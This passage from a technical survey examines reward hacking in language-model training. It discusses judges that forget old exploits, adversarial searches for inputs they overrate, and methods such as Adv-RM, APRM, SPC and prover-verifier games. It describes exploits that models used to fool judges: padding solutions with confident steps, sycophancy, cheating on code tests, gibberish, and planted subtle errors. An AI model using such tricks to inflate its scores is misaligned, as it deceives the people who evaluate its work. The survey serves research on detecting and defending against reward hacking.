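| 3 | False check, 0.9 | Honest work, 0.6 |
| 4 | Invented rule, 0.9 | Honest work, 0.6 |

Lag is the delay between the policy finding a trick and the judge learning to reject it. Both judges lag in the first two batches. Only the first judge forgets: it stops rejecting the false check while learning about the invented rule. The policy then alternates between these two tricks indefinitely without needing a third, which is called cycling.

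If the developer refreshes the judge every k updates and the policy has m tricks for fooling it, a judge that never forgets a trick limits the wasted updates to about m × k. If the judge forgets old tricks as it learns new ones, the policy can return to them indefinitely, and refreshing the judge more often only makes the policy switch between tricks faster. Real judges forget gradually, but they would show similar warning signs, with high accuracy on the batch the judge has just learned from and low accuracy on both the next batch and attempts saved from much earlier.

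Cycling can also happen with step judges, because a trick can fit inside a single step. But the policy will abandon the trick only if the refresh labels it as bad. With boxes of two, outcome labels would not do this, so the policy could keep using the same trick indefinitely.

### Does keeping old attempts help?

*ColdGANs* (2020) reports that judges trained to tell generated text from human text were less accurate on samples from an earlier version of the generator than on samples from the current version. The researchers replaced 1% of the judge's training examples with stored samples, a share taken from research on forgetting.

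Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks, so they drew half of the judge's training examples from a store of all the policy's past answers and half from the current batch. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 41.3% with the store and 35.4% without it. The untrained model scored 29.6%, so the store accounts for about half of the gain. In poetry writing, the rewards of both the policy and the judge still swung up and down even with the store. The validation score did too, although its general trend was upward.

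APRM, a method in which an opponent plants errors for the judge to find, also replays old negative examples. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead limit the reward a policy can get by tricking the judge. Their judge learns to tell human-written answers from the policy's, and they multiply its score by the result of an answer check, so an answer that tricks the judge gets no reward unless it also passes the check.

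The amount of data used to retrain a reward model may matter as much as whether it includes labels from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared three ways to retrain a reward model over four rounds: on the latest labels only, on a sample from every round, or on all the labels collected so far. Using all the labels worked best. The sample was no larger than the latest round's data, so it is a fairer test of whether keeping old labels helps, and it worked only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Forgetting seems to have been a minor problem in that experiment, where the policy restarted from the same model each round.

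### How often should the judge be refreshed?

When a judge needs updating depends on how quickly the policy finds something to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two fixed judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, and the policy trained against it peaked at step 200. The stronger one agreed 92% of the time, and its policy was still improving at the end of training. Updating the judge at step 300 would have been too late for the first policy and might have been unnecessary for the second.

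Updating after every batch isn't always necessary. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model only after every k policy updates and still clearly beats its baselines in summarisation and chat. It does this without new labels, by giving more weight to old answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. This can correct for gradual drift but can't teach the judge about a trick that none of the old answers contain.

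At the other extreme, Singh and colleagues kept training the judge on programs written by the initial model. This judge did worse on all three of their coding benchmarks than one trained on fresh programs. The result favours current data over data that never changes, but gives little evidence about how often to refresh the data. Measuring that would require several runs that differ only in the refresh interval, and a count of how often old exploits return.

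A developer can also schedule updates according to the judge's performance. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes regularly testing a judge of partly finished text on the newest samples. The test measures the probability that the judge scores a random success higher than a random failure. A value near 0.5 means the judge can no longer distinguish successes from failures. The paper treats a good value as necessary but not sufficient, and for steps the test has the same blind spot as PRIME's accuracy curve.

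Updating the judge too late can do lasting damage. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting could not recover after exploiting the reward model in round two. Their true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even with a retrained reward model. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, so even a better judge has few good answers to reward.

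A final test for forgetting is to use the finished judge to train a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards learned alongside one policy can fail to train another from scratch. The judge may be wrong about situations that the first policy had stopped visiting but that a new policy encounters at the start. In contrast, the repaired rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies to near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, though, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

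## How are inputs found that a judge overrates, and does retraining on them help?

Unlike a refresh, adversarial search looks for a judge's mistakes before the policy exploits them. If S(x) is the judge's score for a solution x, the task is to

maximise S(x), subject to evidence that x is bad.

Raising a solution's score is easier than ensuring that the solution is bad. A search that only raises scores will also return good solutions, and a developer who adds those to the training data as bad examples teaches the judge to reject good work.

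### What counts as evidence

The risk of mislabelling genuine responses as exploits varies a lot between tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted responses that a reward model had scored above 0.85 into genuine ones and exploits. In a coding task where the model could cheat on the tests, 303 of 305 were exploits. In a test of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, only 74 of 106 were. Labelling every high scorer an exploit would have been wrong less than 1% of the time in the coding task and 30% of the time in the sycophancy test.

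One safeguard is to start from a solution that people know is wrong and change it only in ways that can't repair it. Tiwari and colleagues did this by using gradients to add tokens to flawed attempts. Another safeguard is to compare the judge's scores with those of stronger judges, though they can be wrong too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked how often a weak training judge gave credit that a stronger panel would not have given. Over training, that rate rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science.

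Researchers can be certain that a judge has overrated an input only in very small domains. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses access-control rules with 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out which facts justify each decision. The model explains a decision by citing facts, and the program checks whether each one mattered. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts, of which only three mattered, and the lenient judge could not penalise the other five. A check on the decision alone ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Written reasoning in general has no such list of valid reasons, so searches for overrated inputs rely on weaker evidence.

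### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as the evidence. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores badly. Both models grade whole responses rather than steps. With scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adversarial policy's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

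R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

Here R₁ is the target, R₂ is the second model, and T(x) is the average score the target gives to responses the model wrote to the same prompt before adversarial training. A response that misses the threshold gets a much lower reward.

The search rewarded each response with the first reward model's score minus λ times the second's, where λ was between 8 and 12. Suppose λ is 10, and the models score one response 3 and 1 and another 1 and −1. They disagree by 2 points in both cases, but both give the first response a positive score, and it may simply be good. The first response earns 3 − 10 = −7, while the second earns 1 + 10 = 11. The search therefore favors responses that the second model scores low.

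Small disagreements are a poor indicator of quality. Bukharin and colleagues compared disagreement with the scores of a larger "gold" reward model, which they used as a proxy for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary responses but −0.70 among the adversarial policy's responses. They therefore keep a response only if its disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

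Each response that passes this filter becomes the rejected half of a training pair, and the preferred half is an ordinary response that the target scores above average. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and search it for weaknesses again. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and they stopped.

Nobody labels these pairs by hand, but the researchers tested the search by attacking three leading published reward models. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores the adversarial response higher while the grader prefers the other one. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, compared 50 pairs per method, and two language models graded a larger set.

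| Reward model attacked | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the language models used as graders may also misjudge such responses, which could explain the 24%. The human figures are encouraging, but they are for the published models, and the retraining experiments used smaller ones. If the training pairs were of similar quality, up to a fifth of them might have a wrong or doubtful label.

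Retraining made later reinforcement learning more stable. Policies stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the policy's highest score improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the search kept finding similar responses. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

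The search failed after two rounds, but this shows only that the reward model had become robust to this particular search. The search's success depended heavily on its design. In an ablation against the same vulnerable reward model, the full search succeeded 93% of the time by a strict criterion, compared with 16% when the two reward models were weighted equally and 0% without the score threshold. A developer who had tried only the version without the threshold would have concluded that the vulnerable model was sound.

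Adv-RM also misses any mistake that both reward models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In their gold-model experiments, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data. Two step judges trained on the same outcome labels might likewise both approve "24 − 10 = 15" in the baker's solution, because solutions that contain this step usually end with the right number of boxes. The search would then miss the error because the judges agree.

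### Edits that should not change the score

Another approach is to edit a solution in ways that don't change its quality. Any large change in the judge's score is then a mistake, whether or not the solution is good. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested step judges with three kinds of edit: adding steps that restate earlier results, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting words such as "clearly". In the baker's solution, an added step might read "So far, we have 24 rolls."

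The study generated 5,000 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, added errors to half of them, and kept 4,687 after filtering. A score counted as inflated if it rose by more than 10% of its original value. The study also measured the correlation between scores and correct final answers before and after each edit.

| Judge | Original correlation | Inflated by added steps | Inflated by reordering | Inflated by confident wording | Correlation lost, added steps | Correlation lost, reordering |
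|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% | −0.059 | −0.014 |

Added steps mostly affected the Qwen and DeepSeek judges, while reordering had more effect on Math-Shepherd and Skywork's judge. RLHFlow's judge was hardly affected, but its scores were already only weakly related to correctness.

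The 47.6% for Qwen's judge includes correct solutions, whose higher scores may do no harm, so it is not the share of bad solutions that the judge overrates. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 also counts as much as one from 0.70 to 0.84. Inflation and lost correlation don't always occur together. Added steps lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027, but its scores became a much worse guide to which solutions were correct.

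Reordering can invalidate a solution and so make its label wrong. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but the annotators checked only a sample. Other invalid solutions may have remained, so some of the judges' reactions to reordering may have been justified.

These edits were fixed rather than found by search, so a policy that adapts to the judge could find edits that inflate its scores more. Three simple defences didn't help much. The best one took the lower of the judge's score and a language model's score. It flagged 19% of solutions with added steps and 34% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged about 5% of honest solutions.

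### Retraining a step judge on its exploits

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) search for similar edits and then retrain the judge on the results. They start from a correct solution and edit it so that its final answer becomes wrong. The edit is an exploit if the judge's score rises anyway. They keep the strongest exploit in each of 25 categories, which combine five kinds of edit with five sizes, because a search for the single strongest exploit tends to return many versions of the same trick.

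Nearly all the exploits they found in Qwen's judge relied on padding, which works when a solution's score is the average of its step scores. Adding m steps with an average score of ū to a solution of k steps that averages r̄ changes the overall score by

m ÷ (k + m) × (ū − r̄).

Suppose a correct solution has four steps, each scored 0.8. Changing the answer lowers the last step's score to 0.4 and the average to 0.7. Adding four sentences that confidently check the work, each scored 0.98, raises the average to 0.84, so the wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. Its lowest step score is still 0.4. On GSM8K, the search found 44 exploits when it used the average and only one when it used the lowest score. This probably helps explain why Tiwari and colleagues, who used the lowest score, found Qwen's judge insensitive to lengthening.

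For the main retraining experiment, Shihab and Afrin searched for exploits on 53 problems and kept 54 others for testing. The training loss was

loss on clean examples + λ × average of max(0, S(edited) − S(original) + margin).

The second term penalises the judge unless the correct original outscores the edited version by at least the margin of 0.10. The first term keeps the judge's scores on clean solutions close to their earlier values, because the judge could otherwise reduce the loss by lowering every score. After 60 training steps, they ran a new search against the retrained judge.

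| Measure on the 54 test problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 14.8% | 3.7–7.4% |
| Largest score gain from an exploit | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Ranking of correct above incorrect solutions (AUROC) | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |

In three runs, retraining made exploits rarer and improved the judge's ranking, but the worst remaining exploit kept more than half of its original strength. The judge's scores also became slightly less reliable as probabilities. Training on clean examples alone changed nothing, while exploits from a random search worked at least as well as those from the 25-category search, so the benefit came from the exploits themselves rather than from how the researchers found them.

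All 20 exploits in the training set were padding, so the experiment gives no information about other weaknesses. Shihab and Afrin also tried new wording for the edits, but that wording seldom fooled even the original judge, so this test couldn't show whether the repair carried over.

Repairing most categories doesn't guarantee safety in the rest. In a simulation with 576 categories of known severity, Shihab and Afrin repaired 96% of them, and the worst remaining attack still had 62% of the original maximum severity. The share of repaired categories limits the average severity but not the worst case. Limiting the worst case requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from a tested one and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Using rough estimates of both for Qwen's judge, they calculated a limit of 0.48, well above the largest gain among the 44 exploits it was based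 on (0.294). The limit fell only once they had counted all 25 categories as tested.

The search also misses wrong steps that leave the final answer correct, because it relies on a wrong final answer as evidence of an error. Suppose an edit inserts "24 − 10 = 15" into a correct solution to the baker's problem with boxes of two, but the final answer is still 7. The search discards that edit no matter how much it raises the judge's score, so the retraining data never include it.

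### Lowering only the scores that were too high

Overrating seems to do more damage than underrating. In the main experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, judges that scored too high reduced the policy's true reward 2.3 times as much as judges that scored too low, at the same rate of ranking errors. In later runs, overrating again did more damage, but how much more was uncertain.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes preference-based reward repair (PBRR), a method that targets such errors. PBRR starts from a reward function that a person wrote for a control task and learns a correction g for each transition (a state, an action and the next state). The repaired reward is the original plus g.

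In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. In a traffic simulation, for example, the original reward was the vehicles' average speed, and the trained policy kept the speed high by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody could join the motorway. Suppose this run earns 10, a run by the reference policy earns 6, and the evaluator prefers the reference run. The repair could fix the ranking by either raising the 6 or lowering the 10.

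PBRR favours lowering the 10. Its loss has three parts:

- a standard preference loss, which makes the repaired reward agree with the comparisons;
- a penalty on g² for both runs wherever the original reward already ranked them correctly;
- a penalty on g² for the preferred run wherever the original reward ranked them wrongly.

The method therefore penalizes corrections least on the rejected run in a misranked pair. The two penalties shrink over the rounds, so the method can still raise a reward that was too low.

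In four simulations (traffic, insulin doses, pandemic policy and a small grid world), PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. Using only the standard preference loss made results worse and less stable, because the repaired reward began to favour the reference policy's poor actions. Even a random reference policy worked.

The preferences came from the simulations' true reward functions, with some random noise, so the experiments avoid most of the labelling problem. The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions with error-free comparisons, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the repaired reward is then unhackable, but only over two policies, the current one and the reference.

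The same idea could suit step judges, since a policy exploits overrated steps. But PBRR compares whole runs, so training g requires inferring which transitions are at fault. If a person prefers a sound solution to the baker's faulty one, that preference doesn't identify step 3 as the problem. Separating that step from its neighbours would take many comparisons in which similar subtractions appear among different steps.

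### Repaired judges and new policies

A repaired judge must still hold up when a policy is trained against it. Beigi and colleagues tested this for reward models that score whole responses. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to exploit a reward model, retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, and then used the retrained model to train a new policy. They also tested Adv-RM and their own method, in which a separate classifier, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to detect responses that look like exploits and reduces their reward. The table gives their percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

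| Reward used for training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code tests | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Original reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Original with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

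Retraining on the Hacker's responses removed about 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 46% of the increase in cheating, though the policy also became less helpful. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share.

They call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor works continuously. That explanation doesn't quite fit their experiment, because they also froze the Auditor before training the new policy. But the Auditor had already faced a Hacker that kept adapting to it, while the reward model was retrained only once. Several rounds of retraining might have narrowed the gap.

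Good labels also improved the Auditor's results. Cheating was 27.9% when Beigi and colleagues treated all of the Hacker's responses as exploits. It fell to 18.4% when they kept mainly those that outscored the human-preferred answer and differed from it in an unusual way inside the reward model. This filter did about as well as choosing exploits by the task's true measure, which gave 19.8%.

There is less evidence for step judges. Shihab and Afrin planned to test their repaired judge on downstream reasoning but did not run the experiment. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closer to such a test, although it replaced the judge's labels instead of adding exploits to its training data. A policy trained against a judge that used human step labels from PRM800K had learned to write empty or nonsensical answers. The researchers trained another judge on the same solutions, with labels from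 their own unsupervised judge, and then trained a new policy against it. The new policy did not write empty answers, but it put its whole solution into one long step, an exploit that a search for empty answers would have missed.

A narrow fix can still be enough for a given run. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used a language model judge as part of the reward. The agent learned to fill its messages with complicated code, which led the judge to accept them wrongly. After the researchers added a separate style check, they saw no hacking in later training runs.

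The result of such a test also depends on which policy is used. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) took a policy that had learned to exploit a flawed reward and trained it for 80 steps on the correct one, after which it exploited the flaw only 3% of the time. Once the flawed reward was restored, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model. A judge with a partly repaired weakness might therefore pass a test with a new policy but fail quickly against the policy that had already found the weakness, which is the one that continues training during a refresh.

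## Does an opponent that plants errors make a better step judge?

A developer looking for steps that a judge overrates needs evidence that those steps are bad. One way to get it is to have a second model, the opponent, put a mistake in a correct step, so that nobody has to look for the mistake. If the opponent learns from its successes, the mistakes it plants should get harder to spot as the judge improves.

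The developer still has to confirm that the opponent broke the step. *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) skips this check in a game about images. One model writes a true claim about an image and then a slightly altered version meant to be false, and a second model decides whether each claim is true. The altered claim always counts as false. But if a chart shows sales rising in both March and April, changing "sales rose in March" to "sales rose in April" produces another true claim. The second model then loses reward for correctly accepting it, and the first model gains reward. The methods for mathematical reasoning below check the opponent's work, but a judge can learn to spot only the errors that the check can detect.

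### Provers that try to fool a verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version of this game with whole solutions in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns the most reward for a right answer that the verifier rates as convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for a wrong answer that the verifier rates as convincing. A solution that doesn't fit the role always earns less than one that does.

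In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier provers. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. People working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

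The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only to get answers right, which the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easier to check.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove that at the ideal end point of their game, the helpful prover always gives right answers that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong answer. The proof assumes that the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee reaching that end point efficiently with neural networks.

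Both properties concern only the final answer, so even an ideal verifier may accept the baker's solution with boxes of two. The sneaky prover has no incentive to write such a solution, because its final answer is correct. The game therefore never searches for unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. The version with a separate rewriting model also labels solutions by their final answers.

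### Corrupting one step at a time

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) moved the game to single steps. Its method, APRM, starts from the worked solutions in the MATH dataset. A generator rewrites a correct step, trying to make it wrong without the judge noticing. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and classifies that step as correct or incorrect. A program then checks whether the step is actually wrong.

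| Rewritten step | Judge's verdict | Judge's payoff | Generator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Correct" | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | +1 | 0 |
| Still right | "Correct" | +1 | −1 |
| Still right | "Incorrect" | −1 | −1 |

The generator gets a higher reward for planting a mistake that the judge catches than for leaving the step intact. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns training with reinforcement learning, with one making five updates while the other stays frozen.

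The judge trains on an equal mix of untouched steps from the worked solutions and wrong steps from current and past generators. Including past generators' steps should keep the judge from forgetting how to catch earlier kinds of errors. The untouched steps guard against the collapse seen in Tango, where the judge always answered "incorrect".

In one published example, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second. After 500 training steps, the generator was miscounting the odd faces. By 3,000 steps, it calculated the probability correctly in each of the two cases but weighted them equally, although one case is twice as likely as the other. This gives 1/4 instead of 2/9, even though the arithmetic is correct.

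APRM's labels don't depend on final answers. If the worked solution to the baker's problem says "24 − 10 = 14" and the generator changes 14 to 15, the step is wrong even though the final answer is still seven boxes. A judge updated on outcome labels, as in PRIME, would tend to mark this step as good. But APRM needs a worked solution for every training problem, while PRIME needs only a way to check the answer.

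### What the labelling program can miss

The program first checks that the rewritten step is a plausible variant of the original. The rewritten step must be between half and twice the original's length, moderately similar in meaning, and different in no more than 35% of its text. The program then compares the two steps' algebra and numbers and looks for illegal operations, unmet theorem conditions, inconsistent units and mismatched variables.

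Much of this measures how far a step departs from the worked solution, but a step can differ from that solution and still be true. Suppose the worked solution says "24 − 10 = 14, so 14 rolls remain" and the generator writes "24 − 5 = 19, so 19 rolls remain after one bag". The new step is true, but a program that compares numbers could label it wrong and so teach the judge to reject a valid route to the answer.

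The program can also miss some errors. The algebraic comparison gives no verdict when it can't extract a formula, and the paper lists unmet theorem conditions as a check without explaining how a program would recognise them. When the program misses an error, the step is still counted as correct and the generator loses a point. The generator therefore learns to avoid errors that the program can't detect, and the judge gets little practice with them.

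This could explain the main weakness that Juneja and colleagues found in their judge. The judge accepted one solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term, and another that applied Jensen's inequality to a function that is concave over only part of the relevant range. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator was too small to plant such errors, but a larger generator won't help if the labelling program is the cause.

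The published description leaves some doubt about how the program worked. Its formula seems to count a step as wrong only if every check finds a fault, so an ordinary arithmetic slip could never count. The example with the averaged probabilities should also have failed the 35% limit, because it is almost twice as long as the original step and shares little of its wording.

### Results in search and in training

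In most of APRM's tests, the finished judge guides another model, the solver, which may try each step up to five times. The table gives the solver's accuracy with APRM's judge and, in brackets, with ReST-MCTS, a judge whose step labels come from tree search and final answers.

| Solver | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 (91.6) | 70.3 (69.1) | 89.4 (84.3) | 94.5 (91.0) | 70.7 (67.4) |
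| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0 (91.0) | 73.0 (68.3) | 90.4 (84.7) | 93.6 (91.3) | 68.0 (66.0) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.4 (93.2) | 74.4 (70.3) | 90.7 (84.3) | 91.9 (90.6) | 60.8 (61.2) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.0 (81.4) | 53.1 (50.7) | 44.0 (40.3) | 65.7 (62.6) | 21.6 (20.2) |

ReST-MCTS beats APRM on MATH-500 with three of the four solvers and ties it with the fourth. APRM's gains are on the other benchmarks, especially OlympiadBench. Since both models were trained on MATH, this fits the claim that adversarial training helps with unfamiliar problems.

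Two solvers scored much higher in the AMC column when they judged their own steps, with no trained judge, than they did with APRM. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.0 compared with 70.7, and Gemma-3-27B scored 73.3 compared with 60.8. (The last two column headings are probably swapped. The untrained methods' scores under "AMC" all match whole numbers of problems out of 30, the number in a year's AIME, while their scores under "AIME 2025" fit the 83 problems of the AMC set.) On SciBench, a set of university science problems, APRM also scored lower than Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, in seven of ten subjects with Gemma-3-12B.

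The paper's "Hard Neg." baseline, apparently a judge trained on a fixed set of difficult errors, is the closest thing to a test of whether the opponent needs to adapt. With GPT-OSS-120B, the baseline came within three points of APRM on every benchmark except OlympiadBench, where it scored 79.2 and APRM 89.4. With Gemma-3-27B, APRM led by 11.4 points on JEEBench, 7.7 on OlympiadBench and 5.4 on MATH-500, but by less than three on the other two benchmarks. An adaptive opponent seems to help, but how much depends on the solver and the problems. A step-level version of Adv-RM, which relies on disagreement between two judges, did worse than APRM on all five benchmarks with both solvers.

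Only one set of runs used a judge as a training reward. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH with GRPO, adding scores from a judge that had finished training to a reward for the final answer.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
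| With ReST-MCTS judge | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 | 23.3 |
| With APRM judge | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 65.7 | 25.3 |

These gains are larger and more consistent than those in search. But the answer reward would have limited reward hacking, and Juneja and colleagues report no run without it. They also don't describe updating the judge while the policy trained, so the judge had finished training against the opponent before the policy could learn to exploit it.

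An attempt's reward is the sum of the judge's probabilities over all its steps, which a policy could exploit by writing more steps. Twelve steps at 0.8 earn 9.6, while four steps at 0.95 earn 3.8. The paper doesn't report how long the solutions became.

The individual examples in the paper are less convincing than the scores. In a chemistry problem, the judge flags a solver for failing to convert centimetres to metres. The solver doesn't write the conversion down, but it did convert, because a height of 0.28 cm gives its pressure of 26.9 pascals only after conversion. In another, a solver evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1, and gets 5. The expression has no value at x = 1, so both the step and the answer are wrong, but Juneja and colleagues describe this as an invalid step that leads to a correct answer.

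### Does APRM's game converge?

Juneja and colleagues claim that their game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and that training approaches it at a linear rate. The equilibrium's existence follows from a standard theorem. The convergence result depends on adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a bonus for varied output to each player's payoff, each with a weight of 0.01.

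These terms make each payoff strongly concave in the player's own strategy, which roughly means that it curves downwards around a single best choice. The paper concludes that the game must therefore be strongly monotone. To define this, let F(z) collect the negative gradients of both payoffs, each with respect to that player's own strategy, for a pair of strategies z. A game is strongly monotone if there is a constant μ > 0 such that, for any two pairs x and y,

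⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖².

The conclusion doesn't follow, because F also depends on how each player's gradient changes when the *other* player moves. A small version of the game makes this clear. Suppose the generator breaks a step with probability q, and the judge, unable to tell, accepts with probability p. Before the extra terms, APRM's payoffs are

generator: q(1 + p) − 1

judge: (1 − 2q)(2p − 1).

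If q and p both start at ½, and q rises by a small amount δ while p falls by δ, the extra terms add about 0.16δ² to the left side of the inequality and the interaction between the players subtracts 3δ². The total is negative, so the game is not monotone. The extra terms would need about nineteen times their weight to change that.

The calculation refutes the paper's argument, but it doesn't show that APRM fails to converge. In this small game, multiplying the generator's whole payoff by four makes the interaction terms cancel without changing how its strategies rank. Games that are not monotone can also converge.

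The theorem has limited relevance to the trained models. It concerns probability distributions over possible steps, while training adjusts neural network parameters. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that gradient-based training may not find the equilibrium, and explicitly does not claim to have found it. The payoffs in the proof also omit the untouched steps that make up half of the judge's training data.

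The techniques inspired by the theory did help in practice. One is a bonus for varied output, and the other is an optimiser that uses the previous gradient to damp the two players' tendency to circle each other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, accuracy on MATH was 91.0 with both techniques, 86.4 without the bonus, 84.6 without the optimiser, and 83.6 without either.

### An opponent whose errors must change the answer

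Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, had designed a similar game some months earlier, but with a different test for planted errors. SPC stands for self-play critic, and its judge writes a short critique before giving a verdict. The opponent, a "sneaky generator", rewrites a step from a language model's solution. The model that wrote the solution then continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if

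- at least 75% of continuations from the original step reach the right answer, and
- none of the continuations from the altered step do.

An altered step that passes this test goes to the judge. If the judge catches the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses, the payoffs reverse. The generator also loses when its step fails the test.

This test is another form of Monte Carlo estimation, so the label for a single step comes from outcomes. The altered step must meet the same condition as a step with a hard label of 0 in *Math-Shepherd*, and the condition on the original step makes the test stricter.

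The baker's slip fails the test with boxes of two because most continuations still reach the right answer. The judge never trains on it as an error, and the generator learns to avoid errors of this kind. The judge might even train on the step as a good example, because SPC samples its "correct" steps from solutions with right answers.

With boxes of five, the slip would normally count as an error, but if even one continuation corrects it, SPC discards the step. The test can also count a valid step as wrong. If the generator replaces an easy method with a sound one that the solver can't complete, every continuation fails.

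SPC's game needs no manual step labels, but both players were first trained on data from PRM800K, which has human labels. Chen and colleagues' claim that SPC removes the need for manual step labels is therefore true only of the game itself. The generator was trained on 13,000 examples built from PRM800K's pairs of correct and incorrect steps, and the judge was trained on 21,800 critiques that agreed with its human labels.

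### What two rounds of the game achieved

Both players started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues tested the judge on human-labeled steps, half correct and half incorrect, so guessing would score about 50%. DeltaBench consists of long chains of reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge | ProcessBench, average | PRM800K, errors caught | PRM800K, correct steps accepted | DeltaBench, errors caught | DeltaBench, correct steps accepted |
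|---|---|---|---|---|---|
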